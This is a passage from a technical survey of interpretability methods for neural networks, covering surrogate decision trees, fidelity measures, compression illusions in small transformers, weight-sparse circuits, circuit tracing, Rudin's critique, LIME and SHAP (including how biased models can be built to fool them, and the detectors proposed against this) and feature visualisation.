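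Researchers still face the same choice between readable and faithful surrogates, though a surrogate that is much harder to read can also be less faithful. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 leaves to a network that reconfigures a power grid. The tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations, or 99.9% when a match within the top three counted. A forest of 100 larger trees matched the preferred action only 63.3% of the time. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the forest averaged over inconsistent labels, because they had drawn three actions at random from the network's probabilities for each situation.

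Some surrogates are meant for software to analyse rather than for people to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees with about 1,800 questions each, so that software can prove properties of them. A proof about the tree applies to the network only where the two agree. Kodavanti (2026), in *NeuroRule*, instead produces if-then rules for people to read, using a process modelled on evolution that rewards rule sets for being short as well as for matching the network. The method works even without the network's training data.

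### What a fidelity score leaves out

Fidelity is an average over a chosen set of inputs, and it can change a lot when the set changes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates g to networks f that predict numbers, and measured fidelity as

λ = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

A perfect copy of the network has a λ of 1. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, trained on the middle 80% of incomes, λ was about 0.65 both on data similar to the training data and in the richest tenth, but 0.289 in the poorest tenth.

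Averages also hide how well a surrogate matches the network close to a decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested surrogates fitted around 50 inputs near a boundary. Their average squared disagreement with the network's probabilities was 0.109 in the region closest to those inputs and 0.044 in the outermost region. The overall average was only 0.054 because just 4.3% of the test samples fell in the closest region.

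Adversarial examples are an extreme case, because an ordinary test set contains none of them. If two networks give identical answers on every test photograph, but one is easy to fool and the other is robust, any surrogate has the same fidelity score for both. It cannot match both on attacked photographs, where their answers differ. Even a score of 100% therefore gives no information about how well a surrogate matches its network on attacked photographs.

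Real networks come close to this. Judging by their accuracies, the ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Ilyas and colleagues must both be right on at least 86.1% of unaltered pictures. Yet under the stronger attack, the ordinary network failed on practically every picture, while the adversarially trained one still got most of them right. Adding a few attacked pictures to the test set barely helps. If one picture in 1,000 is attacked and the surrogate gets every attacked picture wrong, fidelity falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

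A tree that compares single pixels with thresholds is also likely to miss these inputs. A network can add up tiny changes to 150,000 pixel values until its answer flips, but such a tree might read only 15 values on the way to a leaf. Shifting every value by one brightness step changes the tree's answer only if one of those 15 lies within a step of its threshold. In most cases the network will switch to "ostrich" while the tree stays at "cat". The tree's answer looks more sensible, but the tree no longer describes the network. Soft trees add up all the pixels, so they have adversarial examples too, but not necessarily the same ones.

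Generating more inputs at random won't solve this, because random changes of this size almost never alter the network's answer. A researcher could include attacked inputs in the tree's training and test data, but this would cover only the attacks somebody had thought of.

The alternative is to require the surrogate to give the network's answer on every input in a stated domain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates this requirement from fidelity measured on samples. It describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to convert a forest of trees into a single tree that behaves identically. They also proved that just deciding whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, even though a forest is already made of trees.

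### A bracket-matching network in four dimensions

Trees copy a network's answers but not how it produces them. Compression keeps only the strongest patterns in the network's own activations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes compression a safer guide to the network's behaviour on new inputs, using small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

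A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Its attention heads move information between positions. Each position has a query q and each position it can look back to has a key k, both of which are lists of numbers. The head multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The share of attention that position j receives is

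exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

so a key that matches the query well gets most of the attention.

Friedman and colleagues trained their networks to match brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is "}". There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and 200,000 training sequences. The networks had two layers, each with one attention head. Their solution resembled one a person might program. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the latest bracket that is still open.

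The tests used three kinds of new sequence. Some repeated a pattern of opening and closing from the training data with different bracket types, some had patterns absent from the training data, and some were nested more than ten deep. The tests scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

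To simplify a network, Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these varied most. They then kept only the top few directions and ran the network again. With only four directions left, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns their predictions differed considerably, because only the original kept getting the answers right. Replacing each key and query with the nearest of a limited number of typical ones had the same effect.

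Someone who studied the four-dimensional version would wrongly conclude that the network handles new patterns badly. The simplified version seems to mislead because the technique ranks directions by how much they vary, not by how much the answer depends on them. The directions that vary most carry coarse facts, such as whether a position's depth is odd or even, and these are usually enough for familiar sequences. Finer distinctions between depths vary less, so compression removes them first. A version with eight directions still failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

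A different simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, erred in the opposite direction. It doesn't depend on any data, and it matched the original network well on both familiar and new patterns. On deeper nesting, however, it was slightly more accurate than the original. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but spread enough of the rest elsewhere to get the answer wrong. The simplification removed this weakness, so a reader who relied on it would trust the original network too much.

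The effect also appeared in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Compressed attention heads agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, though deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was widest where the network had to repeat a name used earlier. Compressing a single head that seemed to do this copying reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the unfamiliar languages.

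Friedman and colleagues think fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow some of the gaps. None of their tests involved an attack. The new bracket patterns were ordinary, well-formed sequences. An attacker who searched for disagreements between the simplification and the network would probably find many more.

### Networks with almost no connections

Researchers can train a network to be simple from the start instead of simplifying a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every layer to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections for a person to trace.

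They then looked for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out one task. Each of their 20 tasks offered two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still did it well, removing the other parts by fixing their activations at their average values. The circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on those parts.

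The circuit for closing strings works like this:

1. In an early layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. When the string is about to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first unit's output as its key, which directs attention to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second unit's output from there. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

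This takes 12 nodes and nine connections. A one-page description of them fully explains how the pruned model does the task.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A detector is active at each opening bracket, an attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the model closes two brackets. The weakness is that the average falls as the list gets longer, even if the number of open brackets stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, which is correctly above it. In a nested list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, so we would expect the model to close only one bracket when it should close two.

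Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. They also made the model wrongly close two brackets on a flat list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before it. The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability.

This is a better result than most explanations achieve, because the circuit predicted behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find it. The four-dimensional bracket matcher failed that test. One likely reason for the difference is that the circuit is made of the model's own weights, whereas singular value decomposition picks its directions from a sample of data. But long lists and misleading comments are changes anybody can see. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified diagram shows only four, so an attacker could look for inputs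 that act through the others.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, spending about a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. To apply the method to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

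Each circuit explains one task, but a weight can belong to several circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a single weight has one describable role across all of a model's data. Their program sets the weight to zero, finds the passages where predictions change most, and has a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for instance, mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

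The program tests each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

where recovery and inverse are the shares of the lost performance that return in the two cases. If restoring the weight where the rule applies repairs 80% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs 10%, the score is 0.8. A rule passes at 0.75, provided it applies to no more than half of all positions. The strictest count includes only weights whose rules held up reliably on ten fresh portions of text. By that count, 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a describable role, and 9.6% in another sparse model. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%.

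Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but even in the better model, most of the weights that have any effect lack a short description. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model at all. They approximate a dense table of weights W by the product of two sparse tables, A and B, and choose these to minimise the average of

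‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h from sample text. The method worked on single weight tables in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and needed less than 1% of the data that rival methods used. It still inherits the difficulty that Friedman and colleagues found, because the approximation is closest for the activations that sample text produces. There is a version that uses no data, which treats all directions equally and so spends part of its limited accuracy on ones that the model rarely uses.

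### Replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to make a dense language model readable that Anthropic has applied to one of its own commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a block of ordinary units, called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Ameisen and colleagues replace these blocks with a transcoder. This is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts a block's output from what goes into the block. In their cross-layer version, a dictionary item that becomes active in one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers:

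ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(ℓ′ → ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here a(ℓ′) is the list of active items in layer ℓ′, the tables W hold what each item adds to layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of that layer's MLP.

Replacing every MLP gives a complete model that researchers can run. The largest version for an 18-layer test model had ten million dictionary items, of which about 88 were active at each token. It was tested on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easy cases. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the test model and 21.7% for Haiku, and small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

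Half is too low for a stand-in, so researchers mostly work with a local replacement model built for one prompt. It keeps the original's attention pattern fixed and corrects whatever the transcoder got wrong, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also explains. Its output on that prompt matches the original's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues then draw a graph showing which items influence which others. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to items that promote their first letters, and from there to the answer "DAG".

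The correction guarantees the exact match, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. A better test is to alter an item in the replacement, make the same alteration in the original, and compare the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate at one point and less accurate farther away, much like the gradient of an image classifier.

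A replacement can also give the right answer through different steps from the original network's. When the prompt is "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", items for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder compresses this into a few early items. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates the problem in a toy network whose workings are known. The transcoder rewrote multi-step calculations as sums of single steps, and the usual training penalty, which favours few active items, encouraged this. The behaviour stayed the same, but a reader would no longer see the intermediate step.

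Small changes to the input can also change readings based on such dictionaries. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that replacing or adding one token could often change which dictionary items were active while barely changing the language model's own activations.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should not use surrogate explanations. Her main reason is that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would itself be a readable model with the same behaviour, so nobody would need the original. Explanations of black boxes therefore "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong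 can't trust it in any case.

The argument applies to explanations that claim to cover every input. An explanation that covers fewer inputs can be entirely correct without replacing the model. For example, f(x) = x correctly describes a network that computes |x|, but only for positive inputs. The 90% figure is also less damaging than Rudin suggests when users have access to the model, because they can run the model and the surrogate on the same case and check whether they agree. This check doesn't show whether they agree for the same reason.

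Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS quite possibly does not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. A surrogate can therefore use race to reproduce the scores even if race is not an input to the program.

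The same thing can happen with photographs. In ordinary pictures of cats, pointed ears occur together with the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. A surrogate that relies on ears can therefore match the outputs of a network that relies on the patterns, and no amount of ordinary test data will reveal the difference. An adversarial perturbation separates the two features by changing the patterns but not the ears.

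Other critics add that surrogate explanations discourage scrutiny. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises their arguments, including the claim that such explanations are rationalisations and can have their own biases, which makes bias in the original model harder to find.

The main reply is that simplified explanations are comparable to the idealised models used in science. Sullivan (2024) defends this comparison in *SIDEs* and sees the task as telling useful idealisations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that a simplified explanation can inform people as long as they stay aware of where it departs from the model.

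That condition is hard to meet for neural networks because, as Knoks and Raleigh point out, nobody knows what a simplified account omits. A tree fitted to an image classifier fails at points extremely close to almost every photograph. The idealisation reply works best for questions about typical behaviour, such as which symptoms a diagnostic network usually relies on. It is weak for questions about what the network will do in one unusual case.

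*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also objects that interpretable models are themselves simplifications. This is true but doesn't answer Rudin. A short list of rules simplifies the world, but if a court uses the list to decide, the list describes exactly how the decision was made.

Rudin proposes using such models from the beginning. She denies that this generally reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Craven and Shavlik's results from 1995 are weak evidence against her. Their networks beat trees trained on the same data by 3 to 13.5 percentage points, but the trees they extracted from the networks came within 3 points of them on all four tasks, and methods for training simple models have improved since then.

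Extracted trees can also serve Rudin's purpose. Frosst and Hinton propose using the network only to train the tree, which then makes the decisions. The tree's fidelity to the network no longer matters, because the network's decisions no longer need explaining. The only drawback is lower accuracy, by about 2.5 points on MNIST and about 15 on the letters. The drawback is far greater for language models. Gao and colleagues built sparse transformers that are close to what Rudin recommends, but they expect such models never to be efficient enough to compete with the most capable dense ones.

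## Simplification around a single answer: LIME and SHAP

Rudin's objection is weaker when a surrogate covers only one photograph and some altered versions of it. Such a surrogate can be as simple as a weighted sum. LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular explanation methods, use surrogates of this kind. They need only the model's answers, not its weights or gradients, so people also use them on models that aren't neural networks.

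### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains a network's answer to a photograph x as follows:

1. Split the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make an altered copy z by greying out a random selection of patches. Describe the copy by a list z′, with a one for each patch that remains and a zero for each patch that is gone.
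3. Run the network on the copy and record the probability f(z) that it gives to the class in question.
4. Give the copy a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. After thousands of copies, fit a weighted sum g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … to the recorded probabilities. The number wᵢ is the score of patch i.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), summed over all copies, where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

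D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for explanations with more than K patches, so that a reader never sees more than K. For text, words replace patches.

One photograph in the LIME paper showed an acoustic guitar, but the classifier rated "electric guitar" as the most probable class. The patches with positive scores suggested that the fretboard caused the error. The paper also describes a more systematic test, with readable classifiers trained to use at most ten words from any product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

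They also built a classifier that relied on snow to tell huskies from wolves, much like the one in Colin and colleagues' later test, and showed its answers to 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", patch scores can't explain the label because no patch is responsible for it. And if the network's output is highly nonlinear even close to x, no weighted sum will describe it well.

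### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which takes them from game theory instead. Shapley values are a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the M parts of an input, and v(S) is the network's output when only the parts in the set S are present. The score of part i is

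φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i

We start with an empty picture, add the parts one at a time, and note how much the output changes when we add part i. The Shapley value of part i is the average of that change over every possible order.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to give each part one score while satisfying three conditions. The scores and a base value φ₀ must add up to the network's output. A part missing from the input must score zero. And if a network changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's score must not fall.

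A picture with 20 patches has 1,048,576 combinations, so exact calculation quickly becomes too expensive. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any model, uses LIME's kind of fit with no penalty and these weights:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where k is the number of parts present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. The weight is infinite when all parts are present or none are, which forces the weighted sum to match the network in both cases. (In practice a large number will do. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, suggests a million.) Fitted to all combinations, the slopes are exactly the Shapley values. Fitted to a random sample of them, they are estimates.

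With four parts, the weight is 0.25 when one part is present, 0.125 when two are, and 0.25 when three are. So a picture with only one patch left counts as much as a picture with only one patch missing. LIME would give the picture with one patch left far less weight.

A network can't accept an input with missing values, so KernelSHAP has to fill them in. For tables of data, it usually copies them from a sample of other cases, called the background, and averages the network's outputs.

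### Two networks with the same scores

Suppose a picture has two patches, a and b, each either present (1) or absent (0). An AND network outputs 1 only when both patches are present, and an OR network outputs 1 when at least one is. If all four combinations count equally, the weighted sums that best fit these outputs are −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b for AND and 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b for OR.

| Patches present | AND network | Fit to AND | OR network | Fit to OR |
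|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

For the original picture, with both patches, the fit to AND predicts 0.75, while the network gives 1. The bigger problem is that both networks get a slope of 0.5 for each patch, and highlighting shows only the slopes.

Shapley values don't help distinguish the AND network from the OR network. In the AND network, patch a changes the output by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second. In the OR network, it changes the output by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second. The average is 0.5 in both cases, and KernelSHAP gives 0.5a + 0.5b for both networks. This sum is now right when both patches or neither are present, but wrong by 0.5 when only one is.

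Yet covering one patch changes the AND network's answer but not the OR network's. This is the difference a reader would most want to know about, but someone who sees only the two scores of 0.5 has to guess whether covering a patch will change the answer.

LIME's closeness weights can separate AND from OR. If each missing patch cuts a copy's weight to a tenth, the slopes become 0.91 each for AND and 0.09 each for OR, because the fit now mostly reflects what happens when a single patch disappears. But LIME rarely draws any close copies, which weakens the case for weighting them heavily.

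### Repeated runs disagree

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the closeness weights to protect LIME from sampling noise, but Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that the weights cause much of it. In their formulation, with 20 patches and LIME's default for images of σ = 0.25, a copy that lacks one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that lacks half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The chance that a random copy lacks at most one patch is about 2 in 100,000, so roughly nine in ten runs with 5,000 random copies would contain none. The copies then have almost no effect on the fit. The version that Tan and colleagues studied also penalises large scores, and this penalty dominates and pushes all the scores towards zero.

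They measured the result on ImageNet photographs by running LIME with ten random seeds and comparing the 20 highest-scoring patches from each run. They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Even with more than 2,000 copies per run, the index was only about 0.4. Two lists of 20 that share 11 patches have an index of 11/29, or 0.38, so nearly half of each list changed from run to run. The weighted sum also explained almost none of the variation in the network's output.

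Much of this can be fixed. Tan and colleagues draw copies close to the original input more often, instead of drawing all copies with equal probability and then giving most of them little weight. With enough copies, their method gives the same scores as LIME, but its scores settle after only 200 to 400 copies.

LIME has the same problem with tables of data. *S-LIME* (2021) repeated LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer data set, and only three features appeared consistently. The usual measure of fit may not reveal the problem. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations across different encodings of numerical features, and LIME's fit stayed almost constant while its scores changed.

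SHAP's theory guarantees a unique answer, but KernelSHAP only estimates it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a network confidently rejects. One run of SHAP attributes the rejection to the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another run, on the same network and applicant, attributes it to savings, the checking account and credit history. An applicant who wanted to improve her chances would get entirely different advice from the two runs.

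How serious this is depends on the measure. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.007 between repeated KernelSHAP runs and 0.145 between different models, so rerun noise looks minor by that measure. But Hwang and colleagues found that the order of the top features, which people mostly read, can change even when the scores as a whole move very little. In their experiments, retraining the model usually mattered more than rerunning SHAP on small data sets, and less on large ones.

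They also tested replacing the background with a few cluster averages, a common way to steady the results. The runs agreed better with each other, but their scores could be far from those calculated with the full background. So although a trustworthy explanation requires agreement between runs, that agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

### How to remove part of a picture

LIME needs a definition of an "absent" patch, and taking more samples doesn't provide one. If LIME fills patches with black, removing a black cat's patches barely changes the image, so they score close to zero however much the network relies on them. Grey, blurred and averaged fillings have the same problem with patches that already resemble them.

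Filled-in pictures are also unlike anything in the training data. Training rewards a network for its answers on real photographs, so it doesn't determine how the network should respond to a photograph that is half grey rectangles. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". When they black out parts of the scan that don't contain the tumour, the answer changes to "healthy". LIME and SHAP would count this as evidence that the blacked-out parts support the diagnosis. The errors are systematic, because blacking out patches generally pushes the network towards "healthy".

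*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that fillings which remove more information also push pictures out of distribution faster. Using a second model to paint in plausible content didn't resolve this trade-off. One difficulty is that a model that fills in a missing ear realistically may paint another ear, so the information isn't removed.

KernelSHAP's background data causes the same problem in tables. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, give the example of house prices. To remove the price of a large house, SHAP substitutes prices from other rows, and so gives the model large houses at the prices of small ones.

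*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) concludes that an explanation built on such inputs is invalid, because it describes behaviour irrelevant to real data. This seems too strong, because a review with one word deleted still looks like a review, and LIME did well on reviews. The objection is strongest for photographs with large holes in them.

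The alternative is to fill gaps only with values that fit the parts still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that this conditional version and the usual one agree only when the features are independent. A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose half of all pictures contain both pointed ears and a faint texture of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues studied, and the other half contain neither. The network reads only the texture and outputs 1 if it is there. For a picture with both features, the base value is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide:

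- **Usual version:** ears alone leave the output at 0.5, because the texture comes from a random picture. The texture gets 0.5 and the ears get 0.
- **Conditional version:** ears alone raise the output to 1, because every picture with ears also has the texture. Each feature gets 0.25.

The usual version correctly identifies what the network uses, but it relies on artificial pictures that have ears and no texture. The conditional version uses only realistic pictures, but it assigns importance to ears that the network ignores. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, but a reader who sees only the final scores can't tell which one was made. Sarpong and Commey therefore want every study to report how it defined a feature's absence.

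Vision transformers avoid part of the problem because they process a picture as separate patches and can skip the missing ones. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that skipping patches works without retraining, whereas networks built from sliding filters need training on pictures with patches removed.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They leave the network unchanged and pass its class scores s through a correction Ws + b, fitted so that the corrected answer on an altered picture matches the network's answer on the original. With this correction, LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of brain scans better, judged by whether the top-ranked parts were enough to preserve the original prediction. However, the correction is trained to answer "tumor" even for copies where the tumour is gone, and the resulting LIME and SHAP scores describe the network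 plus the correction rather than the network alone.

### The neighbourhood LIME examines

LIME's altered copies are also much further from the original than the word "local" suggests. Blacking out half of an evenly bright picture moves it by √½, or about 0.7, of its length as a vector, and Tan and colleagues measured about that distance for LIME's copies on ImageNet. For a mid-grey picture with 150,528 values, that distance is about 137. Changing every value by one brightness step moves the picture by only 1.5, and an adversarial example needs little more than that. LIME's copies are about 90 times further away than the one-step change, so its scores are almost no help in judging whether a tiny change would flip the answer.

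Another version of Tan and colleagues' method adds random noise to the picture instead of removing patches, which keeps the copies close to the original. But random noise is very unlikely to change the picture in an adversarial direction.

### Innocent explanations for biased models

LIME and SHAP base their scores on a model's outputs for altered inputs. These scores are evidence about its decisions on real cases only if it treats real and altered inputs similarly, and someone with a motive can build a model that doesn't. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed this with data on criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. The models based their decisions on real cases on race or gender, yet the explanations mostly ranked harmless features first. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated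 the experiment with the defendant data and got nearly identical results.

A regulator therefore can't accept an explanation that leaves out race as proof that a model ignores race if the company that built the model has something to gain. But it doesn't follow that explanations of honestly built models usually hide bias.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried to fix this by generating altered inputs that look more like real data. With two of their three generators, LIME became much better at exposing the biased models for defendants and loan applicants, but not for the communities. They suspect that the communities' features depend on each other too strictly for a generator to imitate, since many are shares of a population that must add up to one. SHAP improved less. Using the generators also considerably changed LIME's explanations of ordinary models.

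In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) instead compare each answer with the model's answers to similar real cases and discard any that doesn't fit. Their test caught every deceptive model on the same three data sets without a false alarm. Any alarm threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 worked for SHAP, but for LIME it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know where to set it.

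Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined score was somewhat more robust than either method alone, but they tested it only against models designed to mislead LIME or SHAP, not the combination.

The approaches of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja and of Carmichael and Scheirer both need many real cases. An auditor who has those cases can also run the model on them and directly compare its decisions across races or genders. The models that Slack and colleagues built would fail that check, because their decisions on real cases were biased and only the explanations looked fair.

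## Visualisation: generating the input that excites a unit most

LIME and SHAP explain one answer at a time, using only the network's outputs. Feature visualisation is meant to show what a single unit inside the network responds to in general. The usual technique, activation maximisation, searches for the picture that makes the unit's activation as high as possible.

### Climbing the gradient

Training changes a network's weights and leaves the pictures alone. Activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and changes the picture:

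1. Fill a picture x with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and record the activation a(x) of the chosen unit.
3. Calculate the gradient of a with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move the picture a short way along the gradient, x ← x + η∇a(x), where η sets the length of the step.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising, which usually takes hundreds of steps or more.

If a unit is just a weighted sum, a(x) = w · x + b, its gradient is w everywhere. When pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, gradient ascent raises pixels with positive weights until they reach 1 and lowers pixels with negative weights until they reach 0. With weights of 0.3, −0.2, 0.01 and −0.4, the final image is 1, 0, 1, 0. It shows only the signs of the weights, so the third pixel is as bright as the first, although it affects the activation a thirtieth as much.

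This picture differs from mid-grey by 0.5 × sign(w). The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues adds ε × sign(w) to a photograph, which is the same pattern at a different strength. If ε is one brightness step, the visualisation is about 128 times stronger. The visualisation looks like noise to a person because neighbouring pixels often have weights of opposite sign.

The picture also depends on the kind of limit. If the search limits the length of the whole picture (again measured from mid-grey) instead of each pixel, the best picture is proportional to w, and the third pixel is almost grey. Simonyan and colleagues got a similar effect by maximising S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is a class score and the second term penalises strong pixel values.

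In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so gradient ascent follows a curved path, but without further restrictions the result still looks like noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* describes pictures full of fine-grained patterns that strongly excite a unit but don't occur in real photographs. They thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples. They also attributed the patterns partly to the network's design, because layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring activations leave grid-like traces in the gradient.

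The optimisation also stops at the first local maximum it reaches, so a unit that responds to two quite different things may produce pictures of only one of them. To find others, Olah and colleagues generated several pictures at once and penalised similarity between them, which is how they found the cats, foxes and car bodies for unit 55 in the layer "mixed4e".

### What makes the pictures legible

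Everybody who makes these pictures restricts the search in some way. The simplest restriction penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A unit with two inputs is enough to show what this does. Measure both pixels from mid-grey, give them weights of 1 and −0.8, and maximise

x₁ − 0.8x₂ − (x₁² + x₂²) − λ(x₁ − x₂)²

Without the smoothness penalty (λ = 0), the best picture is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.4, one bright pixel and one dark pixel, which matches the weights. With λ = 10, it is x₁ = 0.071 and x₂ = 0.029, so both pixels are brighter than grey. A reader would conclude that the unit responds to brightness in both pixels, but brightening the second one lowers its activation. The smooth picture excites the unit only about a seventeenth as much as the first picture.

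Another restriction is to shift the picture by a small random number of pixels before each step, so only patterns that excite the unit in several positions remain. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, a shift of one pixel reverses every sign, and over many steps the changes cancel. Stripes eight pixels wide remain almost unchanged. *Feature Visualization* also uses small random rotations and changes of scale.

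A third approach is to write the picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and climb the gradient of their strengths instead of the pixel values:

x = Σ sₖ cₖ φₖ

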